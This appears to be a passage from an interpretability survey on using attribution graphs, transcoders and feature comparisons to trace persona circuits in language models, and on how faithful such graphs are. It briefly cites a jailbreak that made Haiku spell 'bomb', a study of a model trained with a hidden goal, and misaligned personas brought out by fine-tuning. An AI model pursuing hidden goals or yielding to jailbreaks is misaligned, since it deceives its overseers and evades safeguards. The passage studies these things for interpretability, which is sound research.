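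A persona shows across many positions in a reply, but a graph explains only one. The hidden-goal study handled this by tracing the token where the reply departs from what an ordinary assistant would write, which is usually a better choice than the most colourful word. By the time the preschool student reaches "grown-ups", the earlier words have already made a childish ending likely, so the graph would mostly lead back to them. Lindsey and colleagues had this problem with a jailbreak that tricks Haiku into spelling out the word "bomb". Graphs for the next few words showed little except copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal.

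Tracing the beginning of the reply avoids this problem, because none of the persona's words exist yet. The beginning also comes just after the tokens between the user's message and the reply, where the Gemma study looked for features. Lindsey and colleagues found that models often store information on tokens like these. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, the features for the planned last word, "rabbit", were active on the line break before the second line.

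However, the first token can be the same in and out of character. The preschool student's reply begins with "I", but so does Haiku's usual answer to a question about its age, "I want to be direct with you". A path to "I" could therefore reflect either the child persona or a typical Assistant disclaimer.

Tracing the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens makes the question more precise. For the square root of 27, the natural pair is "I", which begins the child's reply, and "The", which begins the correct one, so the target is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "The". If a feature for answering questions adds 3 to both logits, it contributes nothing to the difference and drops out of the graph. If "child speaking" adds 2 to "I" and subtracts 0.5 from "The", it contributes 2.5. Dupré la Tour and Mossing used paired replies in a similar way for whole features. Both methods have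 the weakness that the result depends on the alternative chosen, and if "Um" replaced "The" here, the graph would explain why the child speaks in sentences.

If a persona shows mainly in its general manner, no single pair may be suitable. One option is to trace several positions and keep what recurs. This is promising because, according to Lindsey and colleagues, a feature that is active on neighbouring tokens usually has similar connections at each. Another option is to skip the graph and score features against the whole reply, as Dupré la Tour and Mossing do.

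When fine-tuning brings out a persona, most of the fine-tuned model's graph would describe computation that training left alone. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) graphs only the change. The nodes are features for what fine-tuning added, and the edges between them include effects that pass through the original model's MLPs, so they are less direct than edges in an ordinary graph. The paper studies models trained to reason, which often write "Wait" and reconsider. Much of the input to the features behind "Wait" came directly from the prompt's tokens rather than from other added features, which suggests that they mainly use what the original model already represents. A similar graph for a misaligned persona would support the view that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the Assistant.

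### How much to prune

Ameisen and colleagues chose the 80% threshold by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph readable. On a prompt about an acronym, the resulting graph had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. At 95% it had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, and at 70% it had 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the graph earlier, by tracing back only from the 7,500 most influential features so that the graph fits in memory.

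Tracing a persona probably requires a higher threshold than tracing a fact. Most of the influence on a word like "I" is likely to come from features for English, for questions and for the start of a reply. Lindsey and colleagues call such parts "boring" circuits, because they are essential to the output but don't help explain what is interesting about it. A feature for speaking in character might add a little to every token of the reply but never be among the strongest inputs to any of them, so the default threshold could remove it each time.

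One remedy is to mark the features from the selection stage in advance and keep them whatever their rank. Lindsey and colleagues do something similar with key nodes in their published graphs. Researchers who do this should also report how strong the edges are. Otherwise, a persona feature kept only because it was marked looks as important in the diagram as one that ranked high enough to survive pruning.

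### Grouping by hand or by probe prompts

Researchers' expectations can most easily shape the result when they group features. Someone who expects to find a child persona may put a feature for toys, one for simple sentences and one for classrooms into a single "child" group, and the diagram will then show one strong node. Lindsey and colleagues guard against part of this by fixing their labels and groups before they measure the effects of any intervention. Grouping by hand is also slow. They say a trained person can usually understand a graph in one to two hours, and that this works for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

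*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaces most of this judgement with rules. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five probe prompts that keep the prompt's general form but vary its content. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one probe describes Texas and another defines a capital city. The researchers then record where each feature in the graph is most active on every probe. Fixed thresholds sort the features into four roles: features that respond to one word, respond to a family of related words, are active diffusely across the text, or are active just before a certain word and so seem to promote it. Features with the same role and name form a group.

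On the Dallas prompt, with the small model Gemma 2 2B, the rules sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". The resulting graph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, while a graph a person made for the same prompt scored 0.70 and 0.30. The difference is less impressive than it seems, because the person used only 21 features, and both scores tend to rise as more of the graph is included.

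The intervention tests are more informative about the groups themselves. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state, strengthened those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, their automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the hand-made ones, which used 21 well-chosen features, succeeded 38 times. Random features, matched in number and layer, never succeeded, and the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to meaning, succeeded at most six times. Over all pairs of states, the method succeeded 73% of the time. It worked about as well for book authors (78%) but less well for company founders (42%) and painters (19%), while random features succeeded less than 8% of the time in every category. These figures use the best combination of groups and the best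 steering strength for each pair, but the controls had the same advantage.

Nobody designed these rules for personas, and they would probably need changing. Three of the four roles depend on a feature being most active at particular words. A feature for a child speaking may instead be moderately active throughout the reply, which would put it in the diffuse category. Features in that category are named after the single word that activates them most, so this one could get a misleading name such as "crayon related".

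The idea behind the method carries over better than the rules do. One could keep the question the same and have the model answer as a preschool student, a ten-year-old, a preschool teacher, an adult who can't do sums, and the Assistant explaining how preschools work. Like the columns of the invented pirate table, these comparisons would separate features for the child's voice from features for the topic. They would also help split groups that a researcher had merged too readily.

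*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs (2026)* automates the work in another way, using a language model to label the features and sort them into groups. The study tested this on 15 reference graphs for a single model. The grouping ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features. This would be a drawback for personas, because the same feature may respond to an instruction in the system prompt and help produce the character's voice in the reply, and a diagram that merged the two would hide how the instruction leads to the voice.

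### Tools

The most widely available tool for this work is circuit-tracer, an open library that computes attribution graphs and runs interventions. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Neuronpedia reports in its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, that users can generate a graph in the browser from their own prompt and had already made almost 5,000.

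The library's page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists worked examples for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. One shows how to trace a chosen logit or direction, as the comparison of "I" and "The" requires. Another applies transcoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 to the chat version. This is convenient for studying the Assistant, but transcoders that were not trained on the Assistant may leave part of the persona in error nodes, so the two scores are worth checking before anyone interprets the graph.

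*CLT-Forge* (2026) offers an open library for training cross-layer transcoders on models that have no ready-made ones. The compute required rises quickly with the size of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a dictionary of two million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for one of five million on the 9-billion-parameter version.

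These tools can be used on Gemma 3 4B, the chat model in which the janitor and the dog were so clearly detectable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* has already traced graphs in that model, using its own transcoders and relying on human experts to select the final circuits.

Neuronpedia has added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that includes attention in the attribution graph. It addresses why the reply attends to the system prompt at all, which ordinary graphs leave out. A prompted persona would be a natural test for it.

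## Checking how well the graph describes the model

The local replacement model's error nodes force its output to match the original model's, so the match is no evidence that a graph shows the right steps. A graph of a pirate's reply could still mislead if the transcoder missed part of the computation, if pruning removed a path that mattered, or if the model attended to the pirate instruction for reasons the graph leaves out because it freezes attention. The edges are also estimated at one point on one prompt, so they may be wrong for large changes or other wordings. Researchers have tests for all of these problems but have hardly applied them to personas.

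### What the transcoder misses

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model has a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an error of 21.7%, although it has three times as many features and uses about 235 of them per token instead of 88. These are averages, but it would be easy to measure the error separately on replies in character and on the Assistant's replies. If the error is much higher in character, part of what distinguishes the persona is probably in the error nodes.

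The completeness and replacement scores measure the same problem within a graph. For one prompt, a sentence about patent examiners ending in "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Newer designs have improved these scores only slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets all layers share one budget of active features. Across 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 compared with a fixed budget per layer.

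A high score means that features carry most of the influence, but the graph may still show that influence taking a different route than it takes in the model. On a prompt about capitals, the per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it can't show Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, as they do in the per-layer version. If the model works that way, the merged graph is less faithful despite its better scores. Merging could also reduce a persona that builds up over many layers to a single step.

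### Making the same change in both models

A more direct check is to change a feature and compare the effect with the graph's prediction. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effects on downstream features. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graph was fairly good at distinguishing strong influences from weak ones.

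They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because with a cosine of 0.8 even a perfectly scaled prediction misses 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared effect. The agreement was much worse over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. The largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful than smaller ones. The path from a persona instruction to a reply probably crosses many layers, so a persona graph depends on the less reliable predictions.

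Steering tests on a particular graph can also look more convincing than they are. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention stays frozen, suppressing a feature is almost certain to weaken the features it connects to directly, because those edges were calculated from the same weights. In the preschool student's graph, suppressing the "preschool" features would weaken "child speaking" almost automatically, so the test needs to check whether "I don't know" weakens too. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. Their successful tests therefore support the general direction of a path much better than the values on its edges.

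Pruning calls for a different test, in which one removes everything outside the circuit and sees how much of the behaviour is left. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do this by setting the other components to their average activations. Their measure is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average. Suppose the logit of "Arr" exceeds that of "Hello" by 5 in the whole model and by 3.5 with only the circuit intact, and is 1 lower when everything is averaged. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.5 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.75. They also do the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping the rest. If "Arr" still leads by 2, the result is (2 + 1) / 6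 = 0.5, so half of the behaviour can take another route. They call this second figure completeness too, but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph, and a good circuit brings it close to 0.

With personas, the result depends heavily on which prompts are used to compute the averages. If they are all pirate prompts, the averages themselves include the pirate style, so even a poor circuit would seem sufficient. Averaging over prompts from many personas avoids this.

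### Why the model attended to the instruction

For prompted personas, the graph's most serious omission is probably how attention patterns are computed, because the method freezes them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, a graph that leads from "pirate" in the system prompt to "Arr" doesn't show why the model attended to "pirate".

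Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of it. An attention head decides how much one token attends to another by calculating a score from their two residual-stream vectors:

score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

An attention head's score for a pair of tokens is qᵀWk, where q is the vector at the token that attends, k is the vector at the token it might attend to, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. If an SAE rewrites both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, plus terms for biases and errors. Suppose a "start of reply" feature has an activation of 2 at the last token before the reply, an "assigned role" feature has an activation of 3 at "pirate", and the head's weight for this pair is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate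 how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so a researcher can tell which heads are worth explaining.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for such names from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku suggested common names for aunts instead. They also explained how Haiku answered the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, where the earlier graph was missing the interesting step. Some heads attend to "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option changed Haiku's choice.

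The method uses SAEs at every layer of the residual stream, so it loses the linear edges through MLPs that were the main reason for using transcoders. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives that avoid this problem, but errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. They also had to change 3–10% of all heads to alter the model's answer, apparently because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

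The scores don't fully explain attention either, because tokens compete for it. In the pirate example, a score of 3 would give "pirate" most of the attention if the other scores were near zero. But if a word in the user's question scores 5, "pirate" gets only e³ / (e³ + e⁵), or about 12%. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that matter for this competition. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the competition by working on the final attention weights. Its method, ACC++, splits what earlier components wrote into simple directions that the head can read, and removes the most important ones until the attention falls below a threshold. ACC++ needs no transcoder or SAE, but it can't trace what caused an MLP to write in one of these directions, which transcoder graphs explain well.

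Another approach is to simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, the graphs then describe the retrained model, so someone would have to check that it plays a pirate in the same way as the original.

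Researchers can now often explain why a head attended to a particular token, but the worked examples are about names, opposites and multiple-choice answers. Explaining why a model attends to "You are a pirate" may be harder, because a persona instruction can affect every token of the reply and involve different heads at each one.

### Features that switch on or off

An edge is a first-order estimate of how a small change in one feature affects another, but ablating a persona feature is a large change. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies one way this estimate fails.

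Suppose an SAE uses TopK with k = 2, and its encoder gives "pirate talk" a value of 2.0, "archaic English" 1.0 and "the sea" 0.95, so the first two features are active. A researcher then zeroes a feature at the previous layer, which lowers the encoder's value for "archaic English" by 0.1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The graph predicts that "archaic English" falls to 0.9. But 0.9 is less than 0.95, so "archaic English" drops to zero and "the sea" becomes active at 0.95. The graph misses nearly all of this change because it includes only features that were active before the intervention.

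Li calls the distance between a feature's value and the cut-off its margin. The proposed correction, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the encoder values of all features, active or not, then reapplies TopK. In the example, it predicts the new activations exactly. Li proves that the prediction is exact whenever the model responds linearly to the intervention.

To see how often the problem occurs, Li used publicly available SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two very small language models. In each test, Li zeroed one active feature and measured the effect on the SAE one layer later. In five pairs of TopK SAEs, 74% to 89% of the tests changed which features were active in the later SAE. In those tests, the features that switched on or off made up an average of 73% to 84% of the total squared change.

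Li measures a graph's error as the size of its mistake divided by the size of the true change in activations, so a graph that predicts no change scores 1. The table gives the median errors. The last two columns are for a milder intervention that reduces the feature by 10%.

| SAE pair | Rule | Standard graph, feature zeroed | Margin graph, feature zeroed | Standard graph, feature cut by 10% | Margin graph, feature cut by 10% |
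|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1–2 | TopK | 0.803 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4–5 | TopK | 0.784 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3–4 | TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3–4 | ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

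The standard graph is accurate for small changes but poor for full ablations, which researchers usually test. The margin graph is much better when one feature is removed, but its advantage shrinks as more are removed. When Li zeroed all 16 features active at a position in the first pair, the margin graph did slightly worse than the standard one (0.670 against 0.631). Researchers studying personas often suppress a whole group of features, so they can't rely on the margin graph to correct the problem.

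Surprisingly, the margin graph was worse than the standard graph at predicting what the model would write. Li tested this on the first pair with subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after a plural subject. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into the model and compared the resulting change in the preference for the correct verb with the true change. The mean error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change at all gave an error of 0.237, smaller than the margin graph's.

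In the pirate example, the activation vector has hardly moved, but the SAE's description of it has switched from archaic English to the sea. The reconstruction error must therefore have changed by almost the same amount in the opposite direction. Li's test inserts the new features but keeps the old error, so nothing cancels the change in features. Many features thus switch on or off more because the SAE's description of the model changes than because the model does. Someone who wants to know whether ablating the instruction turns off "pirate talk" should use the margin graph or run the model again, which Li found was usually faster. The standard graph may be better for predicting the reply, though Li tested only one task on one pair.

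These results apply only in part to the transcoders in persona graphs. The ReLU pair shows that how abruptly features switch on and off matters most. Zeroing a feature still moved some other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but those features accounted for only 5% of the change, because a ReLU feature fades in and out gradually. A TopK feature jumps between zero and the cut-off. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, whose features also jump, but its thresholds are fixed, so one feature can't take another's place as in TopK. Its errors probably fall between those of TopK and ReLU, though Li didn't measure a JumpReLU pair.

 

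Li's edges also differ in that they run between SAE features and pass through a whole layer, including its MLP, so part of the error comes from curvature. In a transcoder graph with frozen attention, the direct effect of one feature on another is exactly linear, and applying the thresholds again would predict that effect exactly within the local replacement model. The remaining error would be the difference between that model and the original. Li's models are also tiny, have no chat training and were run on general text, and the main tests measure effects only one layer ahead.

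Li's idea could still help find important inactive features, such as the "known answer" feature that may be missing from the preschool student's graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features one ablation away from becoming active, and the margin gives a way to find them.

### Whether a persona feature survives retraining

A graph also depends on the dictionary that supplies its nodes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU ones, even at the same sparsity. Delisle and Tan reported higher overlap, half to two thirds, for other models and dictionaries, but that still leaves a considerable chance that a particular "pirate talk" feature won't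 reappear.

Changing the dictionary's width instead affects how narrow its features are. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that features became narrower as their transcoders grew, which is why they found no single feature for saying "during". A small dictionary might have one feature for pirates, which a larger one might split into separate features for a pirate's greetings, threats and sea stories. A narrow feature can also take over part of a general one, leaving a "pirate talk" feature that is active for everything a pirate says except greetings. Someone who tests only greetings would then conclude that the model has no pirate talk feature.

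Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across several models and types of SAE, they estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. This is more reassuring than Delisle and Tan's result for GPT-2, which they attributed to massive activations.

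Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features often come from a subspace of a few dimensions that every run finds but divides differently. A persona could easily occupy such a subspace. If a pirate's contempt for authority spans three dimensions, one SAE may split them into "mockery" and "defiance" and another into "insults" and "boasting". None of the features would match, although both dictionaries describe the same three dimensions.

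Li tested whether the connections between features also persist when the SAE is trained from a different seed, using SAEs trained from six seeds on Pythia-70M. Li wrote each feature of one SAE as a combination of a few features of another and used this to translate the graph between them. A score of 1 means the translation is exact, and 0 means it is no better than an empty graph. For the whole graph, including inactive features, using combinations scored 0.57 and matching features one to one scored 0.22. Only a fifth of the feature directions could be translated by a single feature.

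For the part of the graph with active features, the score was 0.85 when the other SAE could use all its features, but 0.47 when it could use only its active ones. Most of the loss came from features just below the cut-off. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. Even two SAEs with the same seed lost almost as much when they were trained on the same data in a different order.

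A path found with one dictionary may disappear with another because its features were just strong enough to be active in the first and just too weak in the second, so its disappearance doesn't necessarily mean the path is wrong. Researchers who want to claim a persona circuit should repeat the search with another seed and another width, and compare groups of features, including those near the activation threshold, instead of looking for exact matches.

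### Whether one persona has one circuit

An attribution graph covers only one of the many prompts a persona has to answer. Franco and colleagues give the best evidence of how much circuits can vary within a single task. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They traced a separate circuit for each prompt with ACC++ and grouped the circuits by similarity.

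In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on which of the two names came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". The same components often appeared in different groups but received different signals in each. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 copies the right name in both word orders, but it responds mainly to the second item in a pair in one order and to vaguer cues about sentence structure in the other.

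They then ran the multilingual model mGPT on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language. The components were largely the same across languages, but some of the signals differed.

"You are a pirate" and "Respond as a pirate" could produce the same reply through different circuits. In the rewording tests on Gemma, many features stayed active under both wordings, but the tests didn't cover the connections between features. The Assistant in the model with a hidden goal used more than one circuit, adding chocolate to a recipe mostly through a learned shortcut and a rhyme to a poem through its general goal. So a persona quite likely has a family of circuits. The family would be persona-specific only if its circuits resembled each other more than they resembled other personas' circuits for the same wording and question.

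Franco and colleagues studied small models and a task with one correct word, so the amount of variation may be different in larger models or on other tasks. They used a language model to write descriptions of the signals, and these were less reliable for the larger models they studied. In GPT-2, 63% of the descriptions passed a statistical test, compared with 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

### Neurons instead of features

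Dictionaries cause many difficulties and may not be necessary. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Many comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output, which have no special meaning, instead of the neurons inside the MLP. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output coordinates. With a better attribution method that needs only one backward pass, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits built from SAE features.

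They then traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction. On most of 50 similar questions, steering just one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

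Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoder features beat neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison removed neurons with low activations instead of running the same tracing method on all of them. Ameisen and colleagues agree that graphs of raw neurons would probably produce many useful insights. They argue for features because features are easier to interpret and give shorter paths, and because a graph is a source of hypotheses to test, not a finished explanation. Paulo and Belrose take a similarly practical view of SAEs, which they see as a useful way to divide up a model's activity but not a list of the features it truly uses.

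*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) claims in its subtitle that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, transcoders sometimes recover units the model already had. Neurons also have the advantage of being the same for everyone who studies a model, because they don't depend on a transcoder's training seed.

Whether to trace a persona through neurons or features probably depends on the claim. Neurons may be enough to show which components make the model say "Arr" on one prompt, because it doesn't matter what else they respond to. But a neuron that also responds to tax law is a poor candidate for a component that is active only for the pirate, and features were invented to solve that problem. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Tracing the same reply with both methods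 would show whether the persona's path depends on the choice of units.

### How far the traced models are from current ones

The preschool student's graph comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was about two years old by October 2026. Ameisen and colleagues called it a frontier model in March 2025, but Lindsey and colleagues described it as Anthropic's lightweight production model, so it wasn't the company's most capable model even then. The hidden-goal graphs come from an experimental model of the same period. Several generations of larger models have followed, and many of them reason at length before replying, so a persona instruction can affect the reply through many more tokens.

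Transcoders might also describe larger models less well. Reconstruction error almost doubled from the 18-layer model to Haiku, despite the bigger dictionary. Tools exist for newer open models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trains transcoders on Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B and examines attribution graphs in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The paper uses the Gemma graphs to study how the work is divided among the experts. A persona graph in either model would be much closer to current practice than anything published on Haiku, and outsiders could check it.

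## Comparing the circuits of several personas

A circuit is specific to one persona only if other personas don't use it, so researchers have to trace several personas in the same model and measure how much their circuits overlap. Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, did this for eight personas in Gemma 2 2B, using SAE features and attribution graphs. Only the abstract seems to be public.

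According to the abstract, the personas share only 21.3% of their features on average, with Jaccard similarities from 0.159 to 0.271. Each persona has between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features, mostly in layers 21 to 24. Amplifying persona-specific features at a strength of 1.0 to 1.5 reliably changes what the model writes. Murugan describes personas as high-level programs built on lower-level language processing.

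The abstract doesn't list the prompts, define a signature feature or compare the overlap with any baseline. Without these details, an overlap of 21.3% could mean either that each persona has its own circuit or that all eight use nearly the same circuit to produce different words.

### What a Jaccard similarity of 0.213 means

If two personas have n features each and share s of them, their Jaccard similarity is J = s / (2n − s), because the union counts the shared features only once. Rearranging gives the share of each set that the other also contains:

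s / n = 2J / (1 + J)

If 21.3% is the average Jaccard similarity, as the range suggests, then in a typical pair of Murugan's personas, each shares about 35% of its features with the other (0.426 / 1.213). Across the reported range, this share runs from 27% to 43%. Reading 21.3% as the share of features in common would therefore understate the overlap.

The sets probably differ in size, since the numbers of signature features differ by more than a factor of two. If one persona has 1,000 features and another has 2,000, a Jaccard similarity of 0.213 means that they share about 527, which is 53% of the smaller set but only 26% of the larger. In an extreme case, a pirate persona might have all 1,000 of the Assistant's features and 1,000 more. Their similarity would be 0.5, and this number alone would not show that the pirate persona has every Assistant feature. Reporting the shared fraction of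 each set separately is better.

An average over pairs also doesn't show whether the same features recur across pairs. Suppose each of eight personas has 2,000 features and every pair shares 35% of them. All eight might share the same 700 features, leaving each persona 1,300 of its own. The shared features might instead differ from pair to pair. If each feature of the pirate persona had an independent 35% chance of belonging to each of the other personas, about 5% of its features (0.65⁷), or about 100, would belong to the pirate alone, and about one would be common to all eight.

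For the same reason, the number of signature features usually falls as a study adds personas. In the independent case, the pirate has 1,300 signature features when compared with one other persona, about 550 when compared with three, 100 with seven and 3 with fifteen. In the common-core case, the number stays at 1,300. Plotting this number against the number of personas would therefore help distinguish a common core from a patchwork, and it requires no new experiments once the sets exist.

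### Thresholds and selection rules

Overlap also depends on how often a feature must be active to count. The results below compare the pirate and the old sailor at different thresholds, using the four features from the invented table of densities near the beginning.

| Minimum density | Pirate's features | Sailor's features | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | All four | All four | 1 |
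| 10% | All four | The sea, archaic English, speaking in character | 0.75 |
| 50% | All four | The sea, speaking in character | 0.5 |
| 93% | Pirate talk, speaking in character | The sea, speaking in character | 0.33 |
| 97% | Speaking in character | Speaking in character | 1 |

The overlap falls as the threshold removes features that are only occasionally active for the sailor, then jumps when only the most general feature remains. A study that reports the overlap at one threshold could therefore have found a very different overlap at another. The number of features kept when an attribution graph is pruned affects the overlap in a similar way.

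The selection rule can also reduce overlap directly. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) looks for personas in a model's weights instead of its features. The subnetworks for a power-seeking persona and a wealth-seeking one have a Jaccard similarity of 0.237, which falls to 0.156 when the method favours weights that distinguish the two. This kind of selection may be useful for controlling a persona, but the lower figure doesn't show that the model itself separates the personas more. If Murugan selected features that distinguish personas, that could explain part of the low overlap.

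### Activations, edges and layers

Counting features as present or absent ignores how strongly they activate. Suppose a "friendly" feature activates at 10 for the Assistant and 1 for a villain, and a "hostile" feature does the reverse. Both features are active for both personas, so the Jaccard similarity is 1. A weighted version takes the smaller of the two activations for each feature, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. This gives (1 + 1) / (10 + 10) = 0.1, which reflects the difference much better. But if both personas also have a feature for the chat format at 100, the weighted score rises to 102 / 120 = 0.85 and mostly hides the difference in character.

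Neither score measures how features are connected. If two graphs of equal size share 35% of their nodes and the edges are spread evenly, only about 0.35² = 12% of each graph's edges run between shared nodes. The Jaccard similarity of the edges would then be at most about 0.07, even if both personas connected the shared features in the same way. A fairer test would be to count how many of the connections between shared features match. Murugan's abstract reports feature overlap, so it doesn't show whether the personas connect their shared features differently.

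The features that differ are in layers 21 to 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, close to the output. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) likewise studied several models and found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. Conservatism and liberalism were more distinct than moral nihilism and utilitarianism.

However, the differences in late layers could simply reflect word choice. A pirate and a teacher use different words, and features that promote particular words tend to be in late layers. Birardi and Paulo's rules for sorting features even require such features to be in the later half of the network. Interpreting the concentration in layers 21 to 24 would require knowing how many of a graph's features usually lie there and how many of the signature features do more than promote a word.

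### What the overlap should be compared with

Suppose a pirate persona talks about ships and a teacher persona talks about grammar, and each uses 2,000 features. They share 500 features for general language and 200 for who is speaking. The other 1,300 in each persona respond to the words and subjects of the reply, and none are shared. The Jaccard similarity is 700 / 3,300, or 0.21, almost exactly Murugan's average. All of the apparent specialisation in this example comes from the words and subjects of the replies, since the features for who is speaking are identical.

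Asking every persona the same questions removes some of this difference. The Transformer Circuits Thread note on the preschool student, for example, asks for the square root of 27 under each system prompt. The replies still differ, though, as when a pirate persona answers a tax question with "Arr". One solution is to put the same reply after each system prompt and compare the features on the reply's tokens. Another is to look only at the tokens before the reply.

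Which nodes appear in a graph also depends on the graph's target. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built two graphs for each prompt in Gemma 2 2B, one for the next token and one for the score of a linear probe, which is a direction in the residual stream that separates, for example, toxic text from harmless text. For the toxicity prompts, about 166 nodes were in both graphs, 190 only in the probe's graph and 347 only in the token's. The Jaccard similarity is therefore 166 / 703, or 0.24, and the same calculation for sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness gives 0.23 to 0.29.

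Two graphs of the same model reading the same prompt can overlap about as little as Murugan's personas do. The two studies behind this comparison may have used different dictionaries and thresholds, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable. But if one persona's graph is built for the output token "Arr" and another's for "Certainly", some of the difference between the graphs comes from the tokens rather than from character. Using a probe for the persona as the target would give both graphs the same target.

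Random sets are the easiest baseline to calculate and to beat. Two sets of n features drawn from a dictionary of N share about n² / N. Birardi and Paulo used a dictionary of about 2.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B, and their graphs typically contain between 600 and 5,000 of them. Two random sets of 2,000 would share one or two features, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.0004. Any two graphs of English text will exceed that. If the random sets of 2,000 came from a pool of 5,700 features that are often active, their expected similarity would be 0.21. Random sets should therefore match the real ones in size, layer and how often their features are active.

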